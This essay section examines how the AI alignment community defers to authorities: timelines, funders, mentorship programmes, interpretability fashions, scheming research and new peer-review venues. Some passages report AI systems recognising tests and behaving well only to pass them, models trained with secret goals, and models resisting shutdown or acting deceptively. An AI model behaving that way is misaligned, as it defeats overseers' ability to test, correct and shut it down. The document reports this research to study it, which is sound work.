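The survey did not ask whether people chose their research because of a timeline they had adopted from someone else, so it is harder to tell which research was chosen that way. Long timelines favour projects that take a long time to produce results, such as basic theory or training doctoral students, while shorter ones favour work on the systems that will probably arrive first. A reader of Cotra's 2022 revision applied this reasoning to it and suggested that if AI automates AI research early, researchers should prioritise making the tools that do this honest and transparent. On current forecasts, someone who started a theoretical programme in 2020 and planned for thirty years of work will have about seven.

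In December 2025, in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky claimed that Open Philanthropy had let a median AI timeline of 30 years and a low estimate of the danger control its funding, and he invited insiders to prove him wrong. He remembered its staff telling him that Cotra's report represented the views MIRI would have to address to get a grant.

Several people disagreed. One said that most of the safety funding had gone to work aimed at shorter timelines and higher risks than those Yudkowsky named, partly because staff thought they could do more good in those scenarios. Another, who had helped build the 2023 successor to Cotra's model, said that the successor's basic argument was in place by December 2021, well before ChatGPT. Both sides relied mostly on memory, and nobody settled the matter by going through the grants. Still, the replies make it doubtful that one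 report influenced the funder as simply as Yudkowsky supposed.

One participant in that discussion recalled a private talk in 2018 by about two people close to Open Philanthropy who took short timelines seriously. The speakers asked listeners to keep this confidential because they feared encouraging others to build AI. If the story is accurate, the published dates that newcomers deferred to did not reflect some insiders' views.

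### Saying whom one defers to

Clarke proposed that people without a view of their own name the person they are following, and that anyone who asks for a date also ask where it came from. One of his sample answers was that the speaker defers to Cotra because she seems to have thought about it most. Another was that the speaker has no independent view and no idea whom to trust.

Benson-Tilsen had made a similar request after describing his own reasons for joining MIRI's research, and he developed the idea in *Tools for deferring gracefully* (2025). He suggested giving two probabilities, one formed before considering other people's opinions and one formed after. Someone who cannot defend a borrowed claim can refer critics to its source and say what would make them stop trusting that source. He also pointed out that naming a source lets listeners discard bad information. Once people knew that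 Cotra's figure for algorithms was wrong, they could correct any forecast labelled as hers, but not one that a friend had passed on as "probably around 2050".

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project's August forecast, Kokotajlo openly adjusted an estimate toward the views of two researchers he respects, Eli Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt. He estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast and that an automated coder would correspond to a factor of 20. His simple model assumes that the gain, meaning the factor minus one, doubles at a steady rate, so it has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings. Survey data from Anthropic suggested a doubling time of about 3.5 months, but Kokotajlo used five, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt thought it was longer. This moves the milestone from about 15 months away to about 21. Because he disclosed the adjustment,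 readers can undo it, and doing so looks more attractive now that progress has been faster than the group expected.

Most people will find this harder than Kokotajlo did, because they often do not know that they are deferring. One of Clarke's readers observed that someone who hears technical reasons for a short timeline may believe they are weighing the reasons when they are really trusting the speaker, who also chose which reasons to mention. Others may know that they are deferring but not say so. Another reader recalled more than a dozen people in 2018 predicting that AI would soon reach a certain capability. They said that smart people they trusted believed it. When he asked some of those trusted people, he found that they had heard it from others who had heard it from Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind. The prediction came true about a year later, so the information was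 good, but the dozen people were repeating one man's opinion.

No one appears to have tested whether disclosure improves a community's forecasts. In Dasaratha and He's experiment, people in dense networks did worse than those in sparse ones unless the first participants guessed from private evidence alone. This supports disclosure only indirectly, because nobody in the experiment labelled a guess as borrowed. A reader of Clarke's post proposed a more direct study of how people defer. Researchers would ask for a person's probability, show them somebody else's, and ask again. They could then compare the second answer with the result of multiplying the two sets of odds. By that rule, a person who starts at odds of one to two and sees an adviser's odds of three to one should end at three to two, or 60 per cent. The rule makes sense only if the two opinions rest on separate evidence, so researchers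 could also tell half the participants where the adviser's number came from and check whether they adjust less when it came from a source they had already used.

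## Laboratories, funders and mentors since 2016

Authority over alignment research has spread out since Yudkowsky's early years, as it has over AI timelines. Much of it now belongs to people who control grants, places on training programmes, and access to the strongest AI models. Researchers can defer to an employer's or funder's priorities by working on the problems they pay for, even while privately disagreeing with them.

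### Access to models

Less than a decade ago, a university group could train a language model with a handful of specialised chips. By 2025, Transformer reports, training a leading model took more than 100,000 chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. Much safety research therefore moved to the companies that own the models, or to non-profits with more money than universities. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, said many researchers feel they have to work in industry to study the best systems, although some company employees have little more access than academics.

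Company researchers have access to unreleased models, which gives them an authority that is hard to check. Sceptics of the fly group could order its flies and repeat the crosses, but nobody outside a company can rerun an experiment on a model it has not released. Companies also control what their staff publish. An anonymous former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who read papers before release and commented mainly on how they would look. He said this influenced which projects people were willing to start. One account from one company is weak evidence, but it suggests that outsiders who defer to company research may be seeing only a selection of it.

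### Who pays

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, is still by far the largest funder. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field, and it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) compares 13 funders, using rough estimates and slightly different categories.

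| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven others together | about $32 million | about $138 million |

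On these figures, Coefficient's share falls from about 72 per cent to about 54 per cent in a year. But some of these funders share donors. Dustin Moskovitz, who with Cari Tuna provides most of Coefficient's money, also gave $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round. Jaan Tallinn gave the rest, and both men give to Lightcone Commons, a newer fund. Other donors increasingly ask Coefficient where to give. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that the organisation directed more than $200 million that year, across all its causes, from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation.

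The judgement behind grants is sometimes more independent than the money. Lightcone Commons relies on part-time evaluators, including Yudkowsky, Soares, Ngo and Benson-Tilsen. Yudkowsky and Soares, who once waited for Open Philanthropy to assess MIRI, now help advise on a funding round of about $45 million.

Coefficient also decides much faster than it did when it reviewed MIRI in 2016. A typical grant now needs active approval from one person besides the investigator. Coefficient approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation. In the 2026 recruitment post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a staff member expected each new hire to direct more than $30 million, and possibly more than $100 million, in the first year. The same post describes a shift towards identifying a gap, designing an organisation to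 fill it and recruiting a founder. When Coefficient works this way, it chooses the research agenda itself, whereas in 2016 it mostly chose among other people's agendas.

The philanthropic adviser Jack Lewars thinks this is too much influence for one organisation. In *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026), he recalls strategy meetings where people asked "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" Phage researchers asked the same about Delbrück, though he did not pay their salaries. Lewars wants several funders of comparable size, so that a blind spot or a scandal at one would not be fatal. He notes that the collapse of the FTX Foundation in 2022 did great damage, even though the foundation supplied a fairly small part of the money.

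Lewars also gives the main objection, known as the unilateralist's curse. A harmful project needs only one enthusiastic backer, so more funders mean more chances of a mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that any one funder would back a given harmful project 5 per cent of the time and refuse a given good one 40 per cent of the time. With five independent funders, the chance that at least one backs the harmful project rises to about 23 per cent, but the chance that all of them refuse the good one falls to 1 per cent. Whether five funders are better than one depends on how much worse it is to fund the harmful project than to lose the good one. Lewars suggests that funders compare notes. This would help most if they formed their own views first, since otherwise they could start a cascade. He acknowledges a conflict of interest, since he advises donors and runs his own fund.

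### Newcomers and their mentors

Many newcomers enter through training programmes that pair them with established researchers. The best known is MATS, originally the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program. MATS's *Summer 2022* describes its first full-scale cohort, which had 31 fellows and 7 mentors. *Summer 2026* reports 120 fellows and 100 mentors, and *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* announced a move to three cohorts a year.

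For the summer 2026 cohort, 2,203 people applied and 126 received offers, or 5.7 per cent. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* explains the selection. A language model first removed people who clearly fell short. Language models then scored the rest against set criteria, and those who passed could apply to particular mentors, who ranked them. In the empirical track, by far the largest, research skill makes up half the score. MATS multiplies that half by 1 if an applicant's experience is directly relevant to the chosen mentors' work, by 0.85 if it is adjacent, and by 0.6 if it is distant. Someone who scores 80 out of 100 on everything keeps 80 with a directly relevant background but drops to 64 with a distant one. This weighting makes sense for a project lasting a few months, but it also favours people who already resemble their mentors, and in Goldman's terms their later agreement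 with those mentors is weaker evidence.

MATS organises its tracks into streams, each led by one or more mentors with a shared research agenda. A fellow therefore adopts someone's priorities on arrival, although a hundred mentors offer many more agendas than MIRI did in 2014. MATS says that 75 per cent of its alumni from before 2026 now work in the field. Many of its mentors come from the organisations that hire these alumni, and the field's largest funder, Open Philanthropy, helps pay for the programme. Its *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024) records $3.4 million for two cohorts. A newcomer who displeases one mentor can find another, but has few ways in if their ideas appeal to none of these mentors, employers or funders. Alex Altair, who was hiring for Dovetail, told Transformer that taking on people he already knew was "just so much easier" than vetting strangers.

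Some people in the field make the opposite complaint, that newcomers defer too little. In a discussion of MATS, one critic argued that beginners produce naive work largely because they learn from other beginners, and wanted more mentors who were willing to teach. The critic reasoned that if the field is making any progress, some people must know more than newcomers do. MATS's side replied that the field would fill with overconfident novices if nobody absorbed what experts know, but would get stuck with its current ideas if everybody absorbed it uncritically. MATS therefore selected people who could learn from mentors, then had them debate their assumptions with each other.

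The critic has some experimental support, since Weizsäcker found that people often fail to follow others when they should. Both complaints can also be true of the same person. A fellow may accept a mentor's choice of problem without question and then ignore good advice about how to run the experiment.

### Three studies of the community

In a 2024 qualitative study of the community, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argued that people interested in effective altruism (a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources), the long-term future and threats to human survival had merged into one "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. The summary published by Princeton CITP, the centre where Ahmed worked, lists the four activities they examined: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They open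 with an imagined student who joins a reading group, follows the forums, takes a job at an AI company and then notices that one community has influenced every step. The study explains well how building a community and producing knowledge can reinforce each other. But it deliberately examines one community in depth, so it does not show whether that community is more closed than, for example, academic economics.

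Two other studies count collaborations. In *What holds AI safety together?* (2026), social science doctoral students collected 200 papers from 2015 to 2025, with 1,815 authors from 363 institutions. They linked each pair of co-authors, with weaker links for papers with more authors. A two-author paper creates a link of strength 1, while a 101-author paper creates links of strength 0.1. Then they measured how often each person lies on the shortest chain of co-authors between two others.

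More than 95 per cent of the authors belonged to one connected network. Fewer than 10 per cent had several affiliations across the papers, but they made up more than 60 per cent of the most central quarter of authors. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produced the most papers, but elite universities were more central because the companies collaborated less with outsiders. The students compared the field to a trading zone, where institutions exchange knowledge, money and legitimacy but stay independent.

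Some of the pattern may be an artefact. Someone with a single paper in the collection is unlikely to show several affiliations or connect distant groups, so both measures partly reflect how much a person publishes. A commenter noted that programmes such as MATS borrow mentors from other institutions, and the students added that fellows may list their universities as their affiliation. Either practice could make universities look more central than they are. Commenters also thought 200 papers were too few. The students had chosen the papers by hand, using forums, a textbook and other reading lists, so they mapped the work that people in the field already considered important.

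Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 about safety or ethics. Safety researchers worry mainly about losing control of powerful systems, and ethics researchers about present harms such as biased decisions. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83 per cent of collaborations were between members of the same group. Only 16.9 per cent of pairs of a safety author and an ethics author were connected by a chain of five or fewer co-author links, compared with 21.5 per cent when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random.

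The divide is real, but less stark than it looks from the headline figure. Just over half of those 4,564 authors had used vocabulary from both sides. Roytburg and Miller also stress that the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between the communities. When the safety and ethics labels were shuffled, the figure was still 53 per cent, so most of this dependence on a few people comes from the general shape of the network rather than the divide between safety and ethics.

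Neither count measures deference. Two people can write a paper together and disagree about nearly everything, and a reader can follow Yudkowsky for ten years without writing a paper with him. Both teams considered using citations but decided against it. A citation may be praise, criticism or courtesy, and much of the influence in this field comes through forum posts and conversation. Roytburg and Miller also left out preprints. To find out whom people defer to, researchers have to ask them, as Clarke and McCaffary did about timelines, or watch what they do when a leader changes course.

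### Mechanistic interpretability

Interpretability research is one example. Chris Olah, one of Open Philanthropy's advisers in 2016, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" and first used it publicly in 2020, when he worked at OpenAI. According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), he wanted to distinguish his approach from saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a model's decision. Olah's group aimed to reverse-engineer the computation itself. Several of its members moved to Anthropic, and in 2021 they turned from images to language models. They found, for example, that a model given the sequence ABABA can predict B next because one component attends to what followed an earlier A.

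Specialists in language processing had been looking inside such models since about 2016, and from 2018 they had a popular workshop on it. Many of the new researchers came from other fields, often because they feared that AI could destroy humanity. Until mid-2023 these newcomers mostly shared results on blogs, forums and chat servers that the older community did not read, and each group missed much of the other's work. One technique copies internal values from one run of a model into another. Neel Nanda, who wrote a popular guide for newcomers, traced it to a 2022 paper, though two groups had used it in 2020. Language researchers complained online that the newcomers kept reinventing old tools. One of them suspected that whether work counted as "mechanistic" depended mainly on its authors' social network.

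The newcomers had the momentum, however. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that work from Anthropic often becomes the focus of the whole area. In 2023 its researchers reported promising results with sparse autoencoders, and many follow-up papers appeared. Sparse autoencoders describe a network's activity as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each item matches a recognisable concept. MATS had become a key way into the area for people from outside machine learning, and charities linked to effective altruism had given millions of dollars in grants. Many language researchers then adopted the label. Saphra and Wiegreffe explain why: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." They belong to the older community and have a stake in who gets the credit, but they thank the newcomers for making the subject popular.

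By 2025 the agenda was no longer Anthropic's alone. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) had co-authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MATS, and several non-profits and universities. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thought the whole effort misguided. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he and a co-author argued that complex systems rarely reduce to simple mechanisms, and that nobody can compress a model of several terabytes into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp without losing the rare cases that matter most for safety. Among the disappointments they listed, DeepMind researchers had spent months finding the components that one model used for a single task, and these worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks wanted the area's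 track record to determine how much attention it gets, instead of "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers".

Some of Hendrycks's evidence is unfair. He counts saliency maps among the failures, although Olah had named the new approach to distinguish it from them. He also recommends representation engineering, a method he helped to develop, which studies patterns across many artificial neurons at once. When he and his colleagues introduced it in 2023, the language researcher Yonatan Belinkov complained that they had ignored five years of earlier work. But Hendrycks was right that Olah's approach had produced little for the effort put into it, and some of Anthropic's rivals came to agree.

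Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority in March 2025, and at the end of November it announced that it had given up on completely reverse-engineering networks. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team spent much of 2024 improving the autoencoders and judged progress by how accurately they reconstructed a network's activity, but nobody knew how accurate they needed to be. The team learned far more from tasks with a definite outcome. For instance, it had predicted that classifiers built on the autoencoders would cope better with unfamiliar data, and they mostly did not. Nanda (2025), who leads the team and helped to found the field, argued in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* for testing methods on such tasks from the start. Wiblin, introducing an interview with him, reported that Nanda's most ambitious vision for interpretability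 was "probably dead".

The retreat was partial, and defenders of interpretability can cite some good results. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to zero. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well in order to pass them. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in its internal activity that corresponded to this recognition, and when they subtracted it, the model misbehaved in about 8 per cent of cases. Sparse autoencoders also proved useful when researchers trained a secret goal into a model and had colleagues who did not know the goal try to discover it. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says interpretability could also help scientists learn from models that predict the structure of proteins, and he expects something like a brain scan for AI within five to ten years.

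The Sonnet result is impressive, but it supports DeepMind's modest programme more than it supports the original one. The researchers understood very little of what the model was doing, and they derived the direction from one pair of contrasting prompts. Autoencoders did no better, despite years of work by hundreds of people.

Prestige probably brought people and money into this research faster than the results warranted, though it was reasonable to follow a promising lead from the strongest group. The correction came fairly quickly, within about two years of the 2023 results. DeepMind had its own models and money, so its researchers could test the method themselves and publicly disagree with Anthropic. People inside the alignment community had objected earlier. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a 2023 essay, describes an audience member at a talk on interpretability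 asking what the point of doing it was.

### Scheming and ape language

In 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues made a more direct charge of groupthink against research on "scheming", in which an AI system hides what it is doing to pursue goals its developers did not intend. They compared this research to work in the 1970s, when several teams reported that chimpanzees could learn a human sign language. Herbert Terrace, who ran one of these projects, then studied recordings of his chimpanzee, Nim, and concluded that it had mostly been imitating its teachers. Summerfield and colleagues warned that researchers studying scheming risked similar mistakes, such as relying on striking anecdotes, running too few control experiments and describing behaviour in human terms.

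In a passage that Transformer quotes, the researchers observed that "a small set of overlapping authors" from a tight-knit community had written most of the papers, and that people worried about AI may over-interpret ambiguous behaviour. They did not dismiss the danger, and a *Vox* reporter who covered the paper thought they wanted more rigour because they took the danger seriously.

Shared authorship shows that researchers could have a common bias, but not that their results are wrong. A defender can also say that a company needs to know whether its model will blackmail someone, whatever the model "intends". But the company also needs to know the cause, because that determines whether the behaviour will appear outside the test. Researchers inside the community have begun to look for causes. DeepMind's team, for example, investigated why models resisted being shut down, and looked for the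 smallest prompt change that would stop them from acting deceptively.

The Sonnet audit is also evidence against the idea that alarmists simply find what they expect. Anthropic's standard tests had been too reassuring, and only a further experiment revealed the problem. But that experiment required access to the model's internal activity, which Anthropic does not give to the public, whereas Terrace needed only the recordings.

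## Attempts to build review for alignment research

Summerfield and colleagues wanted better control experiments in research on scheming. A journal's referees can insist on them, but much alignment research is never refereed. Since 2018, people in the field have tried several ways of getting it reviewed, including a members' website, a small team of volunteers, a conference that paid its reviewers and, most recently, a journal.

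### The Alignment Forum

The team behind LessWrong launched the AI Alignment Forum in October 2018. According to the EA Forum, it replaced a site for agent foundations research that dated from about 2015. The founders wrote in their launch announcement that twenty years earlier they might have invested in a conference or a journal, but they now preferred a website because it allowed "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review". They also hoped that discussion there would help the field agree on standards and methods, which referees in an established field already have and rely on.

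The Forum began with 50 to 100 members, drawn from a handful of organisations and their collaborators, and the founders expected it to grow slowly. They planned to let someone at each of MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and Stuart Russell's Berkeley centre invite others. Everyone else could apply, or write on LessWrong and hope a member would promote their post to the Forum. As at the Ratio Club, outsiders needed someone inside to notice them, although here anyone could read the discussion.

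Members judge posts by commenting and voting. Votes count for more when the voter has more "karma", a score earned from other people's votes. If a veteran's vote counted for five points and a newcomer's for one (invented numbers), two veterans would outweigh nine newcomers. This weighting makes sense if people with high karma judge better. But veterans' tastes also help determine who gains karma, so a high score partly reflects how well someone fits in with established members. Posts also show the author's name, so readers can vote for a well-known author's post before anyone has checked the argument.

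The founders were right about speed and volume. Before the launch, 34 invited researchers predicted that they would together write about one post and three comments a day. The AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021) reports about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments in almost three years, or roughly two posts and eight comments a day. Each post therefore received four or five comments on average, compared with the two or three reports an author typically receives from a journal.

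It is less clear what commenters on the Alignment Forum check. LessWrong holds an annual review in which users reassess older posts, and in the winter of 2022–23 one of the people who ran the Forum asked alignment researchers to take part. In *Review AI Alignment posts*, the organiser said they had hesitated to create anything more official, partly because shared standards are hard to set in a pre-paradigmatic field. Rohin Shah was not very hopeful about the review. He thought comments on the Forum seldom engaged well with details, and typical commenters did not know enough machine learning to judge a paper's details. He expected reviewers to repeat old disagreements about whether a piece of work was worth doing.

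Shah also thought that reviewers would have to reason better than the authors to fix the field's confused arguments. Another commenter replied that reviewers only had to make different mistakes from the authors. Shah accepted this but still did not expect reviewers to catch much. The commenter's point is close to Goldman's test for whether agreement adds evidence.

Some expert review did happen in private. Shah gave authors comments on their papers, and guessed that writing them for the public would take perhaps ten times as much work, because he would have to explain more and hold himself to a higher standard. The comments helped authors, but a newcomer reading a paper could not tell whether an expert like Shah had reviewed it.

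### Why researchers avoided conferences

Researchers who wanted stricter referees could have sent their work to machine learning conferences. David Krueger urged several people outside academia to do so, and gave a stylised account of their answers in *Publish or perish*. They said that it was a lot of work, that they were already working with everyone they wanted to talk to, and that they didn't know how to write such papers and had no time or motivation to learn. Krueger concluded that funders should make funding conditional on work that outsiders could read.

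Krueger also suggested, more cynically, that not publishing creates a "moat". People who want to work on a subject must talk to those already in it, and nobody with more skill turns up to make the existing work obsolete. Commenters objected that anyone can read a forum post for free, while many journals charge. One pointed out that researchers who write only on forums get fewer citations and leave their ideas easier to steal. Krueger replied that he was describing the effect of people's behaviour, not accusing them of bad motives. He is probably right about the effect, because a free post full of local jargon can still keep a specialist out. But lack of time is a simpler explanation for the behaviour.

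Some of them also had a good case. One researcher, who had spent two years on alignment without writing a peer-reviewed paper about it, thought that aiming for a conference could cut progress on some projects by half or more, and believed he reached far more neuroscientists by other means. In the discussion of the annual review, another commenter complained that a four-month wait counts as good at established venues, that few of their referees know alignment, and that reviewers often put in little effort.

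These are reasons to want better referees, but they don't show that the work could do without them. One of Krueger's supporters said referees would quickly reject much of what people on the forums considered progress, because it repeated work those people had never heard of. A co-author of Rice and Manheim's paper on MIRI's mathematics recalled that it had needed heavy rewriting to become a proper preprint, and thought the effort was clearly worthwhile.

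The habit has since weakened, at least for experimental work. A reader of Transformer's article on the field's insularity replied that most MATS fellows now publish at a main conference, and that those who don't are doing research of little interest to academics. Theoretical work on alignment still has no obvious venue.

### The reviews of 2021

Adam Shimi tried to bring academic-style reviews to the Forum itself. In February 2021 he asked readers which posts he should review, in *Suggestions of posts on the AF to review*, and then recruited Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret. In *Review of "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute"*, the three wrote that they wanted to know how much useful feedback people could give if they treated reviewing as part of their job. They also wondered whether any alignment researcher could usefully review any other's work, given how little common ground the field has.

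The reviewers started with a post by Daniel Kokotajlo about what AI developers could do with a trillion times more computing power. He described five possibilities, such as a simulation of evolution and a system trained on every game in a large online shop, and thought these would probably be enough for transformative AI. If so, people should put most of their probability on transformative AI needing that much computation or less, whereas Cotra's report had put only about half there.

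The reviewers found the scenarios worrying and asked for more detail. Their main criticism was that Kokotajlo had not shown that developers could soon get a trillion times more computation. They seem to have misread his argument, which was about how much computation AI needs. It makes smaller amounts more likely to suffice, whether or not anyone ever obtains a trillionfold increase. An organiser of the later annual review agreed with him that the reviewers had not described his argument fairly. The reviewers had admitted that none of them had studied Cotra's report in full. A journal would normally have let Kokotajlo answer before anyone else saw the review.

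In June, Shimi and colleagues published a second review, of a research agenda by Abram Demski of MIRI. The series did not become a regular service, probably because nobody needed it enough. Authors could already post whatever they liked, and a favourable review earned them no recognised credential. Reviewers had to master an unfamiliar subject for little reward. One reader also worried that prominent public criticism would discourage people from sharing rough ideas.

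By January 2023 the organisers of the annual review were offering prizes for reviews instead. *Highlights and Prizes from the 2021 Review Phase* mentions Shimi's project as an earlier round of review of a post by Kokotajlo, alongside new criticism of that post. The post received a disproportionate share of the reviewers' attention, so much of the effort in a voluntary system had again gone to something well known.

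### Paying reviewers at ILIAD

ILIAD, a conference series that features a good deal of theoretical alignment research, paid people to review papers for the proceedings of its 2025 meeting, ODYSSEY. A reviewer earned $200 for a useful review and another $200 if it was excellent. One reviewer of each accepted paper could earn a further $100 by writing a "reviewer abstract", a short public guide to the paper's contents, strengths and weaknesses. Papers received an average of 2.5 reviews at about $300 each, so reviewing a paper cost about $850 including the abstract. The organisers of the Alignment journal, which grew partly out of this experiment, later published these figures.

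When the organisers reported this, they had not yet made the payments or asked reviewers about them. First reports had arrived promptly, but replies after the conference were slow. This might mean that payment should depend on the whole exchange, or only that the conference deadline had kept people working. Authors and reviewers quarrelled very little over the abstracts, though the organisers had expected them to.

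One of the sample abstracts concerns a paper by Demski on updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. A central question is whether an agent that uses the theory would choose to keep using it. According to Demski, the first published proofs that an agent would do so did not appear until 2025, and they relied on strong assumptions. Demski's paper offered a new approach, but the reviewer, Daniel Herrmann, wrote that its theorems also rest on strong assumptions and that readers hoping for surprising mathematics may be disappointed. Herrmann thought the main contribution was a definition of a fair decision problem, though Demski had tailored the framework to updateless decision theory, which makes it less useful for comparing that theory with its rivals.

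A newcomer can do much more with a review like this than with a karma score or a friend's remark that Demski is good. The organisers had told reviewers to explain what led to their assessment, so that readers could decide for themselves without relying on anyone's reputation. The published samples may be better than average, since the organisers chose them as illustrations, but Herrmann's signed review was frank about a well-known author's work.

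### The journal *Alignment*

The journal would make these arrangements permanent. Its managing editors, Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel, announced it in 2026. It will start with foundational research, such as theories of agents, safety proofs and the theory behind interpretability, because conferences serve this kind of work worst. The organisers chose a journal over a conference so they could publish continuously and recruit reviewers from neighbouring disciplines.

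The Alignment journal expects to pay most reviewers between $500 and $2,000. Under one proposed scale, a review earns $100 plus $20 a page, and twice that if it is excellent. The reviewer gets another $100 for each week the review arrives before a four-week deadline, and $300 for writing the reviewer abstract. For a 20-page paper, an ordinary review delivered a week early would earn $600, and an excellent one delivered two weeks early with the abstract would earn $1,500. The organisers consider about $3,000 a paper reasonable, since the research behind a typical American paper costs $50,000 to $200,000.

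They acknowledge that editors might pay their friends more, and that other academics might see the scheme as another way for researchers to pocket philanthropic money. Some government employees, including most reviewers from the UK AI Security Institute, could not accept payment.

Reviewers will stay anonymous while they discuss a paper with its authors, but the journal will normally publish the reviewers' names if it accepts the paper. Authors may ask for changes to the reviewer abstract, and can withdraw the paper if there is no agreement on the wording. Authors gain a citable publication that a university or funder will recognise, which neither the Forum nor Shimi's team could give them.

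The organisers hoped to take their first submissions in April 2026 at the earliest, and eventually to publish papers about a month after receiving them. So far their plans are much better documented than their results, and the ODYSSEY trial is the best evidence about how the design works.

### Who chooses the editors

Four established researchers advise the journal: Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute, Victoria Krakovna and Marcus Hutter of Google DeepMind, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. The managing editors intend to hand control to an editorial board of respected alignment researchers. They will have to choose its members largely by reputation, because the field has no better measure. At first, readers who trusted particular authors will instead be trusting particular editors. This may still be an improvement, because Hutter and Aaronson bring what Goldman would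 call a track record from a neighbouring field. They made their names with mathematics that people outside alignment could check.

Other rules could spread the judging more widely. The journal plans to announce each paper that passes an editor's first look and to let any researcher volunteer to review it. Editors would normally invite at most one of the author's suggested reviewers, and would use language models to search for suitable reviewers in other disciplines. Open Philanthropy had trouble finding neutral experts on agent foundations in 2016, and a wider search might have helped if such experts existed.

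The handling of rejected papers is a weak point, because readers will see reviewers' reasons only for papers the journal accepts. The organisers concede that an anonymous reviewer could still unfairly get a good paper rejected. Pearson's and Punnett's reports on Fisher's 1916 paper would also have stayed private under these rules. A rejected author can at least post the paper online the same day, whereas Fisher had to find another journal.

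The editors will also influence which work the field considers important. The organisers may accept a fairly wide range of papers and give awards to the best. They admit that most of the prestige would then come from the awards, which would be decided less transparently than review and be harder to appeal. They are also wary of speculative philosophy, because seeming even slightly soft could hurt a new journal. Researchers might therefore defer less about whether a theorem is true but more about which theorems matter. Checking how well known the award winners already were would give an early indication of whether this is happening.

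### Papers written by AI

A journal that depends on expert attention is vulnerable to papers that take almost no effort to write. The organisers of the Alignment journal do not expect poor AI-written papers to overrun it when it opens, but they think the problem may grow with the journal. They will probably give editors software that detects AI-written text, because text that is obviously AI-written still tends to be poor. A positive result would only prompt an editor to look more closely.

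Some conferences restrict the use of AI instead. ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, had authors and reviewers choose between two policies. One banned language models, and the other let people use them to understand a paper and polish their writing, but not to judge the work. In surveys that the Alignment journal's organisers cite, about 40 per cent of reviewers strongly preferred the ban and about 30 per cent strongly preferred the looser policy.

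The journal's organisers doubt that anyone could enforce a ban on reviewers using AI, and they plan to let everyone use it. Authors and reviewers would be responsible for any mistakes they pass on, and reviewers would have to disclose their use. Before a paper goes out for review, software would look for errors that an editor can easily confirm. If the software proves reliable, it might eventually return flawed papers to their authors automatically.

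The organisers cite a large trial at AAAI-26, a general AI conference, where each of 22,977 papers received a clearly labelled AI review costing less than a dollar. Survey respondents rated these reviews above the human ones on six of nine measures, and one of the biggest gaps was in spotting technical errors. But only 13.8 per cent of reviewers said the AI review had changed their evaluation, and 49.4 per cent said it had missed things a person would catch. The AI reviews were also weak on novelty and significance. AI can therefore supply much of the detailed checking that Shah found lacking on the Forum, but it is less help in judging whether a result matters. For example, software may be able to confirm that Demski's theorems follow from his definitions, but people still have to decide whether his definition of fairness is useful.

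AI also helped people write better reviews in an experiment at ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference. An AI system read more than 20,000 reviews and privately suggested improvements to the reviewers, such as making a vague comment specific. Of those who received suggestions, 27 per cent revised their reviews. Evaluators who compared the two versions blind preferred the revised one 89 per cent of the time.

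At *Alignment*, reviewers would see an AI report only after submitting their own, so that they form their impressions independently. But reviewers may already have consulted a chatbot privately, and if three of them used the same one, an editor could mistake its output for agreement among three experts.
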